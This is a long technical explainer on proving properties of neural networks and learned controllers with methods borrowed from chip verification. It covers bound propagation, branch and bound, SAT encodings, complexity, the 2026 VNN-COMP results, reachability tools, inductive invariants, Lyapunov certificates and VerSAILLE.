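Most of the improvement comes from bound propagation. The tool replaces each input with the range of values it may take, then computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes *z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b* before its ReLU. To find the largest possible *z*, the tool takes the top of each *h*'s range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative. The opposite choices give the smallest *z*. The ReLU then turns a range from *l* to *u* into one from max(0, *l*) to max(0, *u*). The resulting range is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every value the unit can take and possibly some that it can't.

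A network with two hidden units shows what can go wrong. Let *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The property *y* ≤ 1 is true because *y* is the absolute value of *x*. But the ranges of *h*₁ and *h*₂ don't prove it, since each runs from 0 to 1, which gives *y* a range from 0 to 2. Treating the ranges separately ignores the fact that both units depend on the same *x*. The first unit reaches 1 only when *x* is 1, and the second only when *x* is −1.

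Splitting on the sign of *x* solves the problem. If *x* ≥ 0, then *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ equals *x*, so *y* is at most 1. If *x* ≤ 0, then *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ equals −*x*, so *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Here a better kind of bound makes the split unnecessary. When a unit's *z* can be negative or positive, the graph of the ReLU bends at zero, and the whole graph lies on or below the straight line that joins its two end points:

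ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

In the example this gives *h*₁ ≤ (1 + *x*)/2 and *h*₂ ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. When the tool adds these bounds, *x* cancels, leaving *y* ≤ 1. Tools that pass linear bounds like these through the network, instead of plain ranges, keep some of the information about how units depend on each other.

Lines are not always enough either. Take *q* = ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − ½) on the same range of *x*. Its largest value is ½, at *x* = ½, and the property to prove is *q* ≤ 0.6. Since the second unit is subtracted, the tool has to bound it from below. The line α*z*, where *z* = *x* − ½, is a valid lower bound for any α between 0 and 1. The best choice is α = ¼, which gives *q* ≤ ¾, too weak to prove the property. If the tool splits the range at *x* = 0, the left half gives *q* = 0, and on the right half α = ½ gives *q* ≤ *x* − (*x* − ½) = ½, so the property holds on both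 halves.

A team at the University of Illinois leads the development of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the contest in 2026. The α in its name refers to the slope, which the tool tunes for every unit to make the final bound as tight as it can. The β refers to extra terms that carry information from splits into the bounds.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound is the procedure that combines the two ideas:

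1. Search for a counterexample, usually by starting from random inputs and changing them step by step in whatever direction brings the output closer to a violation.
2. If the search fails, compute bounds. If they prove the property, stop.
3. Otherwise choose a unit whose sign the bounds leave undecided, and split the problem into the case where it is on and the case where it is off.
4. Compute new bounds for each case, discard the cases that they prove, and split the rest again.

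For a ReLU network this process must end, because once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network computes a weighted sum, and linear programming (a standard method for optimising under linear constraints) can settle that case exactly. For small networks with few inputs, tools often split the input ranges instead, as in the example.

Splitting can take too long because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose *n* copies of the two-unit network sit side by side, each with its own input, and the property is that their outputs add up to at most *n*. With plain ranges, a copy contributes 1 to the bound if the tool has split on its input and 2 if it hasn't, so the tool must split on every input to bring the bound down to *n*. That makes 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a thousand for ten copies and more than a billion for thirty. With lines, each copy contributes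 1 from the start, so the tool doesn't need to split.

A tool has to check at most 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns for an ACAS Xu network, and how close it comes to that number depends on its bounds. One of the contest's benchmarks uses networks rewritten to have more undecided units while computing exactly the same functions, which makes the same properties harder to prove.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 contest, gives a sense of how much splitting adds in practice. It searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. Across the contest's regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Finding violations seems to be easier than proving there are none, as is often the case with chips.

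### Networks as circuits

Some networks are simple enough for chip-checking software to handle almost directly. In a binarized network, every weight and signal is either +1 or −1. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) represents these values as 1 and 0, so that each unit becomes a small logic circuit. The circuit compares each input bit with the matching weight bit, counts the matches and outputs 1 if at least half of them match. With inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and weights 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, three of the five pairs match, so the unit outputs 1.

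The team wired these circuits together and added a circuit for the property. Chip engineers call the combination a miter, a circuit whose single output should always be 0. Standard hardware tools translated the miter into a logical formula. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy such a formula, then searched for an input that made the output 1.

One property required that the network never classify a picture as both a priority road sign and a stop sign with high confidence. For a traffic-sign network with three hidden layers of 500 units, the solver proved in about half an hour that the two scores could not both reach 95%. It found pictures for which both reached 40%. For 60%, it reached its 90-minute limit without an answer. Cheng and colleagues suspect that such cases are hard because they lie close to the point where the property changes from false to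 true.

Units in the same layer often share part of their weights, so the team counted the shared part only once to save work. This halved most solving times, although it slowed the 95% proof from 31 minutes to 41. It also let the team check a network with layers of 1,000 units, on which the plain method had run out of memory. All four results for that network, the largest in the study, were counterexamples rather than proofs.

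Few deployed networks are binarized, but many are quantized, meaning they compute with small whole numbers, often of eight bits. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) checked a quantized network exactly as it runs, including every rounding step. In such a network the ReLU becomes a staircase with a flat step for each output value, which makes linear programming very inefficient. They therefore encoded the arithmetic as operations on bits and used a solver built for checking hardware and software.

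Their network recognised handwritten digits with 52,650 parameters (weights and biases) of six bits each. The property was that its answer stays the same when each pixel changes by up to a given number of steps. With one step, their method settled all 99 test cases. With four steps, it settled 54, about 56%, while the previous method settled one. Most of the gain came from bound propagation, which the solver needed to make the search manageable even with an exact hardware-style encoding. Without the interval analysis that limits the solver to the parts of the staircase a unit can reach, the share of solved cases across all step sizes fell from 81% to 27%.

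A more recent approach trains circuits from the beginning. In a logic-gate network, each unit is a two-input gate such as AND or XOR. The wiring is random and fixed, and training chooses each unit's gate from the sixteen possible. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on tables of personal data, such as income and credit records. To test fairness, they gave two copies of a network inputs that differed only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity, and checked whether both copies gave the same answer whenever the first copy's confidence exceeded a threshold.

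This is a strong property because it covers every possible pair of people, not just small changes to one example. The solver found the lowest safe threshold for nearly every model within eight hours. The exceptions were models with more than 100 gates per layer for one credit dataset. Solving also slowed near the threshold, as it did for Cheng and colleagues. The results are encouraging, but a 900-gate circuit is tiny by the standards of chip design.

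### How hard the problem is in theory

Network verification is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, however long it takes to find one. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of them.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, retrace both halves of the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given a pattern of which units are on and which are off, linear programming can quickly find a violating input or show that the pattern has none. It is at least as hard as every other problem in NP because a ReLU network can encode any formula of 3-SAT, the problem of finding true and false values that satisfy a list of three-part "or" conditions.

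To imitate a 3-SAT formula, the network takes each variable as an input between 0 and 1 and computes "not *x*" as 1 − *x*. For a condition whose three parts add up to *s*, it computes ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(*s* − 1), which is 1 if at least one part is 1. A last unit adds up the values of the *m* conditions, subtracts *m* − 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if all the conditions hold. The network must also rule out inputs such as 0.5, which it can do with the absolute-value trick from the two-unit example, because ½ − |*x* − ½| is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A fast way to decide whether the output can reach 1 would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

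Henzinger and colleagues had concluded that quantized networks were even harder to verify. They proved the problem PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a program can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Alsmann and colleagues explain that many people have misread this result. The result depends on a richer specification language, in which a property can refer to individual bits, and on the number of bits being a separate input. A few digits can specify an enormous bit width, so the numbers in the calculation can be vastly longer than the description of the problem. For a network that is already quantized, as it would be on a real device, the problem is NP-complete in both the richer specification language and the simpler one. In this sense, quantization makes the worst case neither harder nor easier.

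NP-completeness alone does not prove that verification must be slow, because as of early December 2026 nobody has settled whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem in NP has a fast solution. Researchers used to strengthen the argument with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. If it were true, the imitation above would make verifying networks similarly slow. But an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic also published a faster-than-exponential algorithm for 3-SAT. The hypothesis can therefore no longer be used to argue that verification must take exponential time.

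The new algorithms do not provide a fast verifier. To use them, a tool would first have to turn the network into a formula with variables for every step of the arithmetic. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs but about 13,000 parameters, each used in a multiplication of many bits. An algorithm that is faster than exponential in the size of that formula may still be slower than splitting on a few dozen undecided ReLUs. Worst-case results are also a poor guide to how hard individual networks are to verify. The contest includes a hundred networks that imitate random 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

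### What the 2026 tools can prove

VNN-COMP is the best overall guide to what is practical. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which discourages guessing. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which stops benchmarks with many cases from dominating the total. All tools run on rented machines of equal cost, and since 2025 there has been no bonus for speed.

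The regular track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, containing 3,373 cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 benchmarks for the year before. α,β-CROWN finished first, as it had in 2025, with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. It settled 3,164 cases, or 94%. Vibecheck settled 3,108, PyRAT 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. Vibecheck was a surprising runner-up because two people at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

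The winner's results on five benchmarks show how little the size of a network reveals about the difficulty of a proof:

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarized traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
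| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 is impressively large, with 138 million parameters, but each proof about it covers only one photograph and small changes to its pixels, in some cases to a single pixel. An ACAS Xu proof covers a whole class of encounters, which is much closer to what a chip engineer means by a property. The success rates aren't directly comparable either, because the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude many of the easy cases.

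No tool in the contest proved any property of the three binarized networks in the traffic-sign row. Binarized networks are simple as circuits and suit SAT solvers, but they can be awkward for the methods that work best on other networks. Most of the tools are designed for ReLUs, whose graphs bend, whereas a binarized unit's output jumps from −1 to +1.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One benchmark tested image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The most accurate classified 85% of the test pictures correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per picture, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that 60% of the pictures were classified correctly and would still be if each pixel changed by up to two brightness levels out of 255. It ran out of time on another 14%. For changes of up to eight levels, the best classifier got only 58% of the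 unaltered pictures right. Ordinary networks get well over 90% on the same task, so networks that are easier to verify are currently much less accurate.

The contest also revealed errors in the tools. The judges rejected no answers from Vibecheck, one from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from a newcomer called Agate, whose author traced part of the problem to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. The judges can easily catch a false counterexample by running the network on it, but they can detect a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample.

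On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be right, but the judges had rejected ten of its answers elsewhere. The contest was also unlikely to expose a mistake, because the benchmark's creators had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples. The SAT solvers behind many chip proofs can write out each step for a small independent program to check. Ladner and colleagues list the same requirement for network tools as a longer-term goal.

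### Finite but hard to take apart

Chip engineers rarely verify a whole processor at once, even though a processor, like the largest network in the contest, is finite. Their tools trace backwards from the signals in a property and delete all the logic that cannot affect them, which often leaves a small fraction of the chip.

Leaving out the parts that a property doesn't depend on doesn't shrink an ACAS Xu network, because each output depends on all 50 units of the last hidden layer, and each of those depends on all 50 units of the layer before, back to the five inputs. Logic-gate networks are wired more sparsely. Each gate has two inputs, so in a three-layer network an output gate depends on at most eight input bits. But the network adds up many such outputs to reach its decision, so a property of the decision still depends on most of the circuit.

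Engineers also divide a chip at its interfaces. The Core i7 team could verify one microinstruction at a time and state what each part of the circuit relied on, because people had designed the parts for a purpose. Numbers also pass through a network's hidden layers, but no one specified what those numbers should satisfy. Bound propagation instead computes ranges and linear bounds for them, starting again for each query. These bounds are sound, but they get looser from layer to layer, and engineers can rarely learn from them what a layer is for.

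Interpretability researchers try to work out how trained networks compute their answers, and their findings might supply the missing descriptions. If they could show that one group of units finds the largest number in a list and another copies it to the output, a proof could treat the groups separately, as a hardware proof treats an adder and a multiplexer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, and tried 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy for them.

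The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof's length grows exponentially with the length of the input. Shorter proofs used an explanation of how the network finds the maximum. The team found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, which supports the basic idea. The difficulty was that the explanation left out part of the weights. A proof has to allow for the worst case from this part at every step, and the worst cases add up even if they would almost never occur together. This was a serious problem even for networks that only picked the largest number.

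Proofs therefore need something close to a complete explanation, and the prospects for one have become worse. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from the goal of fully explaining networks because this had proved difficult. The team now favours safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months, including tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Such tools already help Anthropic monitor its models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. One company's change of plan doesn't show that complete explanations are impossible. A partial explanation can help someone watch a model for signs of trouble, but a proof still has to account for everything the explanation misses.

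## Proving a property of the controller in its feedback loop

In a feedback loop, each action changes the network's next input, so a proof about a single decision does not cover the whole loop. Chip engineers have the same problem with any design that has memory, because an input can affect the registers for thousands of clock cycles. They have several ways of proving properties of such designs, and researchers have tried most of them on learned controllers.

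### Designs with memory

The most direct method is to compute the reachable set. The tool begins with the set of starting states, *R*₀, and repeatedly adds every state that the design can enter in one more step:

*R*ᵢ₊₁ = *R*ᵢ ∪ {*s*′ : the design can step from some *s* in *R*ᵢ to *s*′}

The set is complete when a round adds no new states. Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point. In Singhal's small circuit, *R*₀ contains one state, *R*₁ three and *R*₂ all five, and the next round adds none. A finite design always reaches a fixed point, since the set can't keep growing.

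To avoid listing states one by one, some tools store a set as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one bit after another and merges identical parts. A 30-flop register has more than 500 million states with an even number of 1s, but the diagram only has to track whether the count so far is even or odd, so 59 tests are enough. However, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues explain in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* that the diagrams often explode in size on arithmetic circuits, which are everywhere in modern chips.

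In bounded model checking, the tool gives up on computing the whole set. It makes a fresh copy of the design's variables for each of *k* steps and writes one long formula:

*Init*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (¬*P*(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬*P*(*s*ₖ))

*Init* describes the starting states, *T*(*s*, *s*′) is true when the design can step from *s* to *s*′, and *P* is the property. If a SAT solver finds values that make the formula true, they describe a counterexample cycle by cycle. If none exist, the property holds for *k* steps but could still fail at a later step. A full proof of even a small module can take days or never finish, as Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues note in *Neural Model Checking* (2024), so engineers often settle for this bounded result.

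Induction can extend a bounded check to runs of any length. For example, suppose a three-bit counter starts at 0 and repeatedly counts from 0 to 3. Its logic also defines transitions from the states it never enters, with 4 leading to 5, 5 to 6, 6 to 7, and 7 to 0. The property to prove is that the counter never holds 5. With ordinary induction, the tool looks for a state that satisfies the property but leads directly to one that violates it, and it finds 4. The proof fails even though the counter never reaches 4.

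*k*-induction checks that *k* good states in a row are never followed by a bad one. With *k* = 2, a counterexample would need a good state followed by 4 and then 5, but no state leads to 4. A bounded check shows that the property holds in the first two states of the run, so it holds forever. The same method needs *k* = 4 to prove that the counter never holds 7.

Engineers can also rule out the unreachable states with an inductive invariant *I*, like the range that protects the Pentium's division. It proves *P* if it meets three conditions:

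*Init*(*s*) ⇒ *I*(*s*)

*I*(*s*) ∧ *T*(*s*, *s*′) ⇒ *I*(*s*′)

*I*(*s*) ⇒ *P*(*s*)

For the counter, "the value is at most 3" meets all three conditions. Each condition involves at most one step, so the check is no harder for long runs than for short ones, but finding *I* is hard.

An algorithm called IC3 builds the invariant automatically, one piece at a time. For the counter, it looks for a state that leads to 5 and finds 4. It then looks for a state that leads to 4, finds none, and records that 4 is unreachable. Next, it tries to generalise this result to other states. In binary, 4 is 100, and the last two bits don't matter because no run from 0 sets the first bit to 1. Excluding every value that begins with 1 removes 4, 5, 6 and 7 together and completes the proof. On a real design, IC3 repeats this process many times. It keeps one over-approximation of the states reachable within one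 step, another for two steps and so on, and stops when two neighbouring sets are the same.

### One loop worked through

A loop with real numbers shows which of these methods still work outside a chip. Suppose *x* is a vehicle's distance in metres from the middle of its lane, negative on the left and positive on the right. At each step the controller chooses a correction *u*, and a gust of wind *w* pushes the vehicle to either side:

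*x*′ = *x* + 0.5*u* + *w*, with *u* = −*x* and *w* between −0.2 and 0.2

The vehicle starts within 0.1 of the middle and must stay within 1 of it. The controller could be a network with two ReLUs, since ReLU(−*x*) − ReLU(*x*) equals −*x*.

Substituting −*x* for *u* gives *x*′ = 0.5*x* + *w*. If the vehicle is within *b* of the middle now, it will be within 0.5*b* + 0.2 after the next step. A less precise tool might record only that *x* and *u* both lie between −*b* and *b*. It would then have to allow for the worst combination, *b* + 0.5*b* + 0.2.

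| Step | Exact bound on the distance | Bound if *x* and *u* vary independently |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.3625 | 1.2875 |

At step 3 the careless tool reports a possible violation that no real run can produce. The cause is the same as in the absolute-value network, where separate ranges lost the connection between two units. The error is worse here because each step starts from the previous step's inflated result. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, identifies this compounding as a basic challenge for neural feedback loops, and notes that some methods assumed the controller could produce its extreme outputs in every state. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools often had large errors of this kind.

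With exact bounds, the fixed-point computation never stops, although for a chip it must eventually stop. After *k* steps the bound is 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.5ᵏ, which approaches 0.4 but never reaches it, so every round adds new states.

An inductive invariant avoids both the false alarm and the endless computation. The interval from −1 to 1 contains the starting states. If *x* is in this interval, then *x*′ is at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 from the middle, so no step can leave the interval. This proves that the vehicle always stays in its lane.

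### Proofs for a limited time

Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, applied bounded model checking almost unchanged to a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. Each unrolled step covered 20 milliseconds and contained both the network and a numerical approximation of the physics, which alone took over 400 constraints. Their solver checked three steps, or 60 milliseconds of balancing, in eleven minutes and ran out of time on the fourth.

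They then extended the solver to treat the network and the physics as single operations instead of hundreds of small ones, which let it handle 500 steps, or ten seconds, in little more than a minute. That result was for a simple property, which mostly required pushing ranges forward from the inputs. For a harder property that also required reasoning backwards from outputs to inputs, they reported results for up to ten steps. The ranges also tended to grow very wide over long runs, so the 500-step check needed 1,024 bits of precision.

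Most current tools compute reachable sets. At each control step, a tool bounds the network's output over the current set of states, then uses the physics to compute how those states evolve until the next step. Better tools keep the connection between *x* and *u* by expressing both in terms of the same variables, plus an error term. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines linear bounds on the network with polynomials that describe the plant's motion. In the lane example, this approach would preserve the relation *u* = −*x* and give the exact bounds.

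The cruise-control problem is part of an annual comparison of these tools. Sasaki and colleagues report that four tools took part in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The comparison used 12 benchmarks, whose controllers have at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. The table gives some of the results, leaving out immrax, which reported on only five benchmarks.

| Problem | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
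|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 3 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 5 s | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 6 s | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | Proved in 2 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 8 s |
| Cart and pole | 10 s | Proved for a smaller starting region | Not proved | No result |
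| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The quadrotor has twelve state variables, and its starting region is wide in six of them. CROWN-Reach divided that region into 1,024 pieces and checked each one. JuliaReach succeeded only with a region a hundred times narrower in all six directions, and so a trillion times smaller by volume. For the cart and pole, CORA shrank the starting region to 40% of its width in each of four directions, leaving under 3% of the volume. The cart-and-pole benchmark covers 500 control steps, as many as Scheibler and colleagues managed for their simple property, but its requirement is much harder to meet because the pole has to be almost perfectly upright and still from eight seconds on.

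The two navigation rows suggest that training matters as much as the choice of tool. CORA took almost seven minutes on the first controller but about two seconds on the second, which developers had trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points.

In the docking problem, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches another:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

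Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The starting region seems to contribute too. At one corner, the speed is already 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so a bound that is 2% too loose makes the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of starting speeds, which leaves far more room. But CORA's computed set also exploded over the 40 seconds while simulated runs looked stable, so the narrow margin can't be the whole explanation.

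One benchmark produced counterexamples instead. Its nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft is approaching. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above the other and descends towards the other's height at one of four speeds. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations that the advice allows, the system meets the requirement at 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and violates it at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the worst allowed acceleration, the system meets the requirement only at 19.5.

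These violations mean that the aircraft came within 100 feet of each other vertically, not that they nearly collided. The requirement covers only ten seconds, and at the start of that period the aircraft are still 25 seconds from meeting horizontally.

The 2025 comparison used the same 12 benchmarks, and the set of solved problems has barely changed since then. JuliaReach cut one proof from 40 minutes to 14, but speed alone did not settle the open cases. Tools that check single decisions can handle some networks with millions of parameters, so the size of the controller is probably not the main obstacle. Errors accumulate each time the network and the physics interact, which happens many times in a loop with many short steps.

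### Proofs for all time

A cruise controller has to be safe on journeys of any length, so a proof that covers only five seconds is not enough. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) uses *k*-induction to remove the time limit from proofs about Aurora, a network that decides how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. Aurora reads three measurements of delay and lost data for each of its last ten decisions. It has one hidden layer of 48 units, and a positive output increases the sending rate.

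One property was that if conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually speeds up. This is a liveness property, which no bounded check can prove. The tool whiRL 2.0 instead searched for *k* consecutive states in which conditions are excellent and Aurora does not speed up. If no such sequence exists from any starting state, Aurora must speed up at least once in every *k* consecutive steps with excellent conditions.

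The formula contains *k* copies of the network. Consecutive copies share nine of their ten sets of measurements because the history advances one decision at a time, which considerably restricts the search. The proof succeeded at *k* = 2 within a few seconds. Proving the matching property, that Aurora eventually slows down if conditions stay poor, required *k* = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

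Aurora suits this method unusually well. The network is tiny, and the proof needs almost no model of the Internet because it allows any measurements that count as excellent or poor. The team also found that several Auroras with similar training scores behaved very differently on inputs outside their training data. A proof for one of them would therefore not carry over to another.

Proving an inductive invariant is difficult for larger networks because each step combines the network with the plant. General-purpose solvers can reason about the plant but have trouble with the network, while the reverse is true of network verifiers. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) uses both. A network verifier bounds the controller's output over a set of states, and a solver then checks that the plant stays inside the invariant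 for every output within those bounds. If the check fails, the method divides the set of states and tries again.

The lane example shows why the division helps. For *x* from −1 to 1, the network verifier bounds *u* between −1 and 1, so the solver has to allow *x*′ to reach 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, and the check fails. For *x* from 0 to 1, *u* is between −1 and 0, and the worst case is 1.2, which is still too large. For *x* from 0.5 to 1, *u* is at most −0.5, so the worst case is 1 − 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.95, and the check succeeds. For *x* from 0 to 0.5, *x*′ is at most 0.7. The two negative pieces are mirror images of these, so four pieces complete the proof.

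In experiments, this method took seconds for networks with up to two layers of 1,024 units. Checking the whole step as one formula timed out after an hour on every network larger than two layers of 56 units. However, the method requires someone to supply a candidate invariant first.

### Training a certificate

Researchers can also train a second network to serve as the proof. The classic form is a Lyapunov function *V*, which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

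*V*(*s*′) < *V*(*s*), unless *s* is the target

In the lane example without wind, *V* = *x*² works because each step divides it by four. If the condition holds throughout the set where *V* is at most some number *c*, then that set is an inductive invariant, and every run that starts there approaches the target. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges. With gusts of wind, *x*² is certain to fall only while the vehicle is more than 0.4 from the middle, so the certificate guarantees only that the vehicle approaches the band within that distance of the middle.

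Training usually alternates with checking. A program adjusts the controller and *V* until the conditions hold on sample states, and a verifier then searches for states where they fail. Those states are added to the training data, and the process repeats until the verifier finds none. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) uses α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The training method doesn't have to be proven correct, because a bad certificate fails the check. A failed check doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, since a different certificate might pass.

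The method has mostly succeeded on small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a complete proof for a controller that keeps an iron ball floating at a chosen height, a system with three state variables. The controller appears to work over a larger region than the proof covers. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) reduces the verifier's work by choosing network structures for which *V* is automatically positive, but leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work. The VNN-COMP contest also includes certificates for a simplified quadrotor. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the benchmark's designers made it easier for the tools by replacing the equations of flight with a small network trained to imitate them.

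Researchers in chip verification have borrowed the idea in turn. Giacobbe and colleagues train networks to act as invariants for ordinary hardware designs, and a solver then checks a single step. On tasks that concern only safety, their method roughly matches the best existing tools. On tasks that combine safety and liveness, it is faster than the leading model checkers on 61% of tasks and at least a hundred times faster on 43%. *Whiel* (2026) splits the work similarly for software, with a language-model agent proposing parts of an invariant and a verifier accepting or rejecting them. This seems a good use for an unreliable but inventive system, since a wrong suggestion only wastes time.

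### Staying inside a safe envelope

Control engineers already know a great deal about how to brake in time or keep aircraft apart. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, present a method called VerSAILLE that reuses this knowledge. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that mix separate decisions with continuous motion. A typical statement in it has this form:

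*initial conditions* → [(*controller*; *motion*)\*] *safe*

Proving that a controller is safe in its feedback loop means proving that if the initial conditions hold, the system is safe after any number of rounds of control and motion. The controller can be a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of actions without choosing among them.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a very simple example. A car at position *p* must never reach a wall at 0. The controller sets the velocity *v* and runs again within at most *T* seconds. One suitable envelope permits any *v* for which

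*p* + *vT* > 0

If *v* is negative, the car is closest to the wall at the end of the interval, where the condition keeps *p* above 0. If *v* is positive, the car moves away from the wall. So *p* > 0 is an inductive invariant, whichever permitted velocity the controller picks. An engineer can prove this in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for the logic, before anyone trains a network.

VerSAILLE then derives a formula that is true exactly when an action lies within the envelope, and checks whether the network can ever break it while the invariant holds. For a network *N* that chooses the car's velocity, a counterexample would be a position with

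*p* > 0 and *p* + *T* × *N*(*p*) ≤ 0

If no such position exists, the envelope's proof also applies to the network, so the network is safe for all time. The query covers one decision and contains no equations of motion, because the envelope's proof already accounts for them. Errors therefore cannot compound from step to step. A new version of the network needs only the second check.

Most envelopes lead to harder formulas than this one. For instance, braking distance grows with the square of speed, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which encloses each nonlinear condition between linear pieces and passes the simpler queries to an existing verifier.

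The straight pieces can produce false counterexamples, so Mosaic checks each counterexample against the original condition. It does this separately for each pattern of active units. Within a pattern, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the exact check involves only those few inputs and no hidden units. Mosaic also avoids examining the same region repeatedly. In the collision-avoidance study, it produced about 19,000 queries, whereas simple rewriting could have produced 39 trillion.

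That study used networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, each with six hidden layers of 45 units. Other researchers had already proved an envelope safe for this task. Teuber and colleagues considered an intruder in level flight, between 6 and 40 seconds from a near collision, and covered the full range of heights and climb rates that the networks accept. They checked eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict". Only the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took around 20 minutes.

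The other six were unsafe. For each, the tool listed every region of inputs that leads to a forbidden advisory, and the number of regions ranged from 5,259 to 49,428. Leaving an envelope need not cause an accident, since an envelope can forbid actions that would have been harmless, but the team replayed concrete examples that ended in near collisions. In one, a network's advisory switched from climb to descend, and a near collision followed six seconds later.

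The two proofs do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and a less thorough search with climbing and descending intruders found counterexamples even for the two networks proved safe. The largest networks the team verified had 270 ReLUs. Someone also has to find and prove the envelope, which is realistic for braking and collision avoidance but much less so for tasks that control engineers have not already analysed.

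VerSAILLE looks like the most convincing transfer of methods from chip verification to learned controllers so far. Its guarantee has no time limit and covers a broad range of inputs, and it found problems that tests had missed. A network that steered an airship performed very well on average, but the analysis showed that unlikely wind patterns could make it unsafe across a large part of its input space.

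### The compressed ACAS Xu networks in flight

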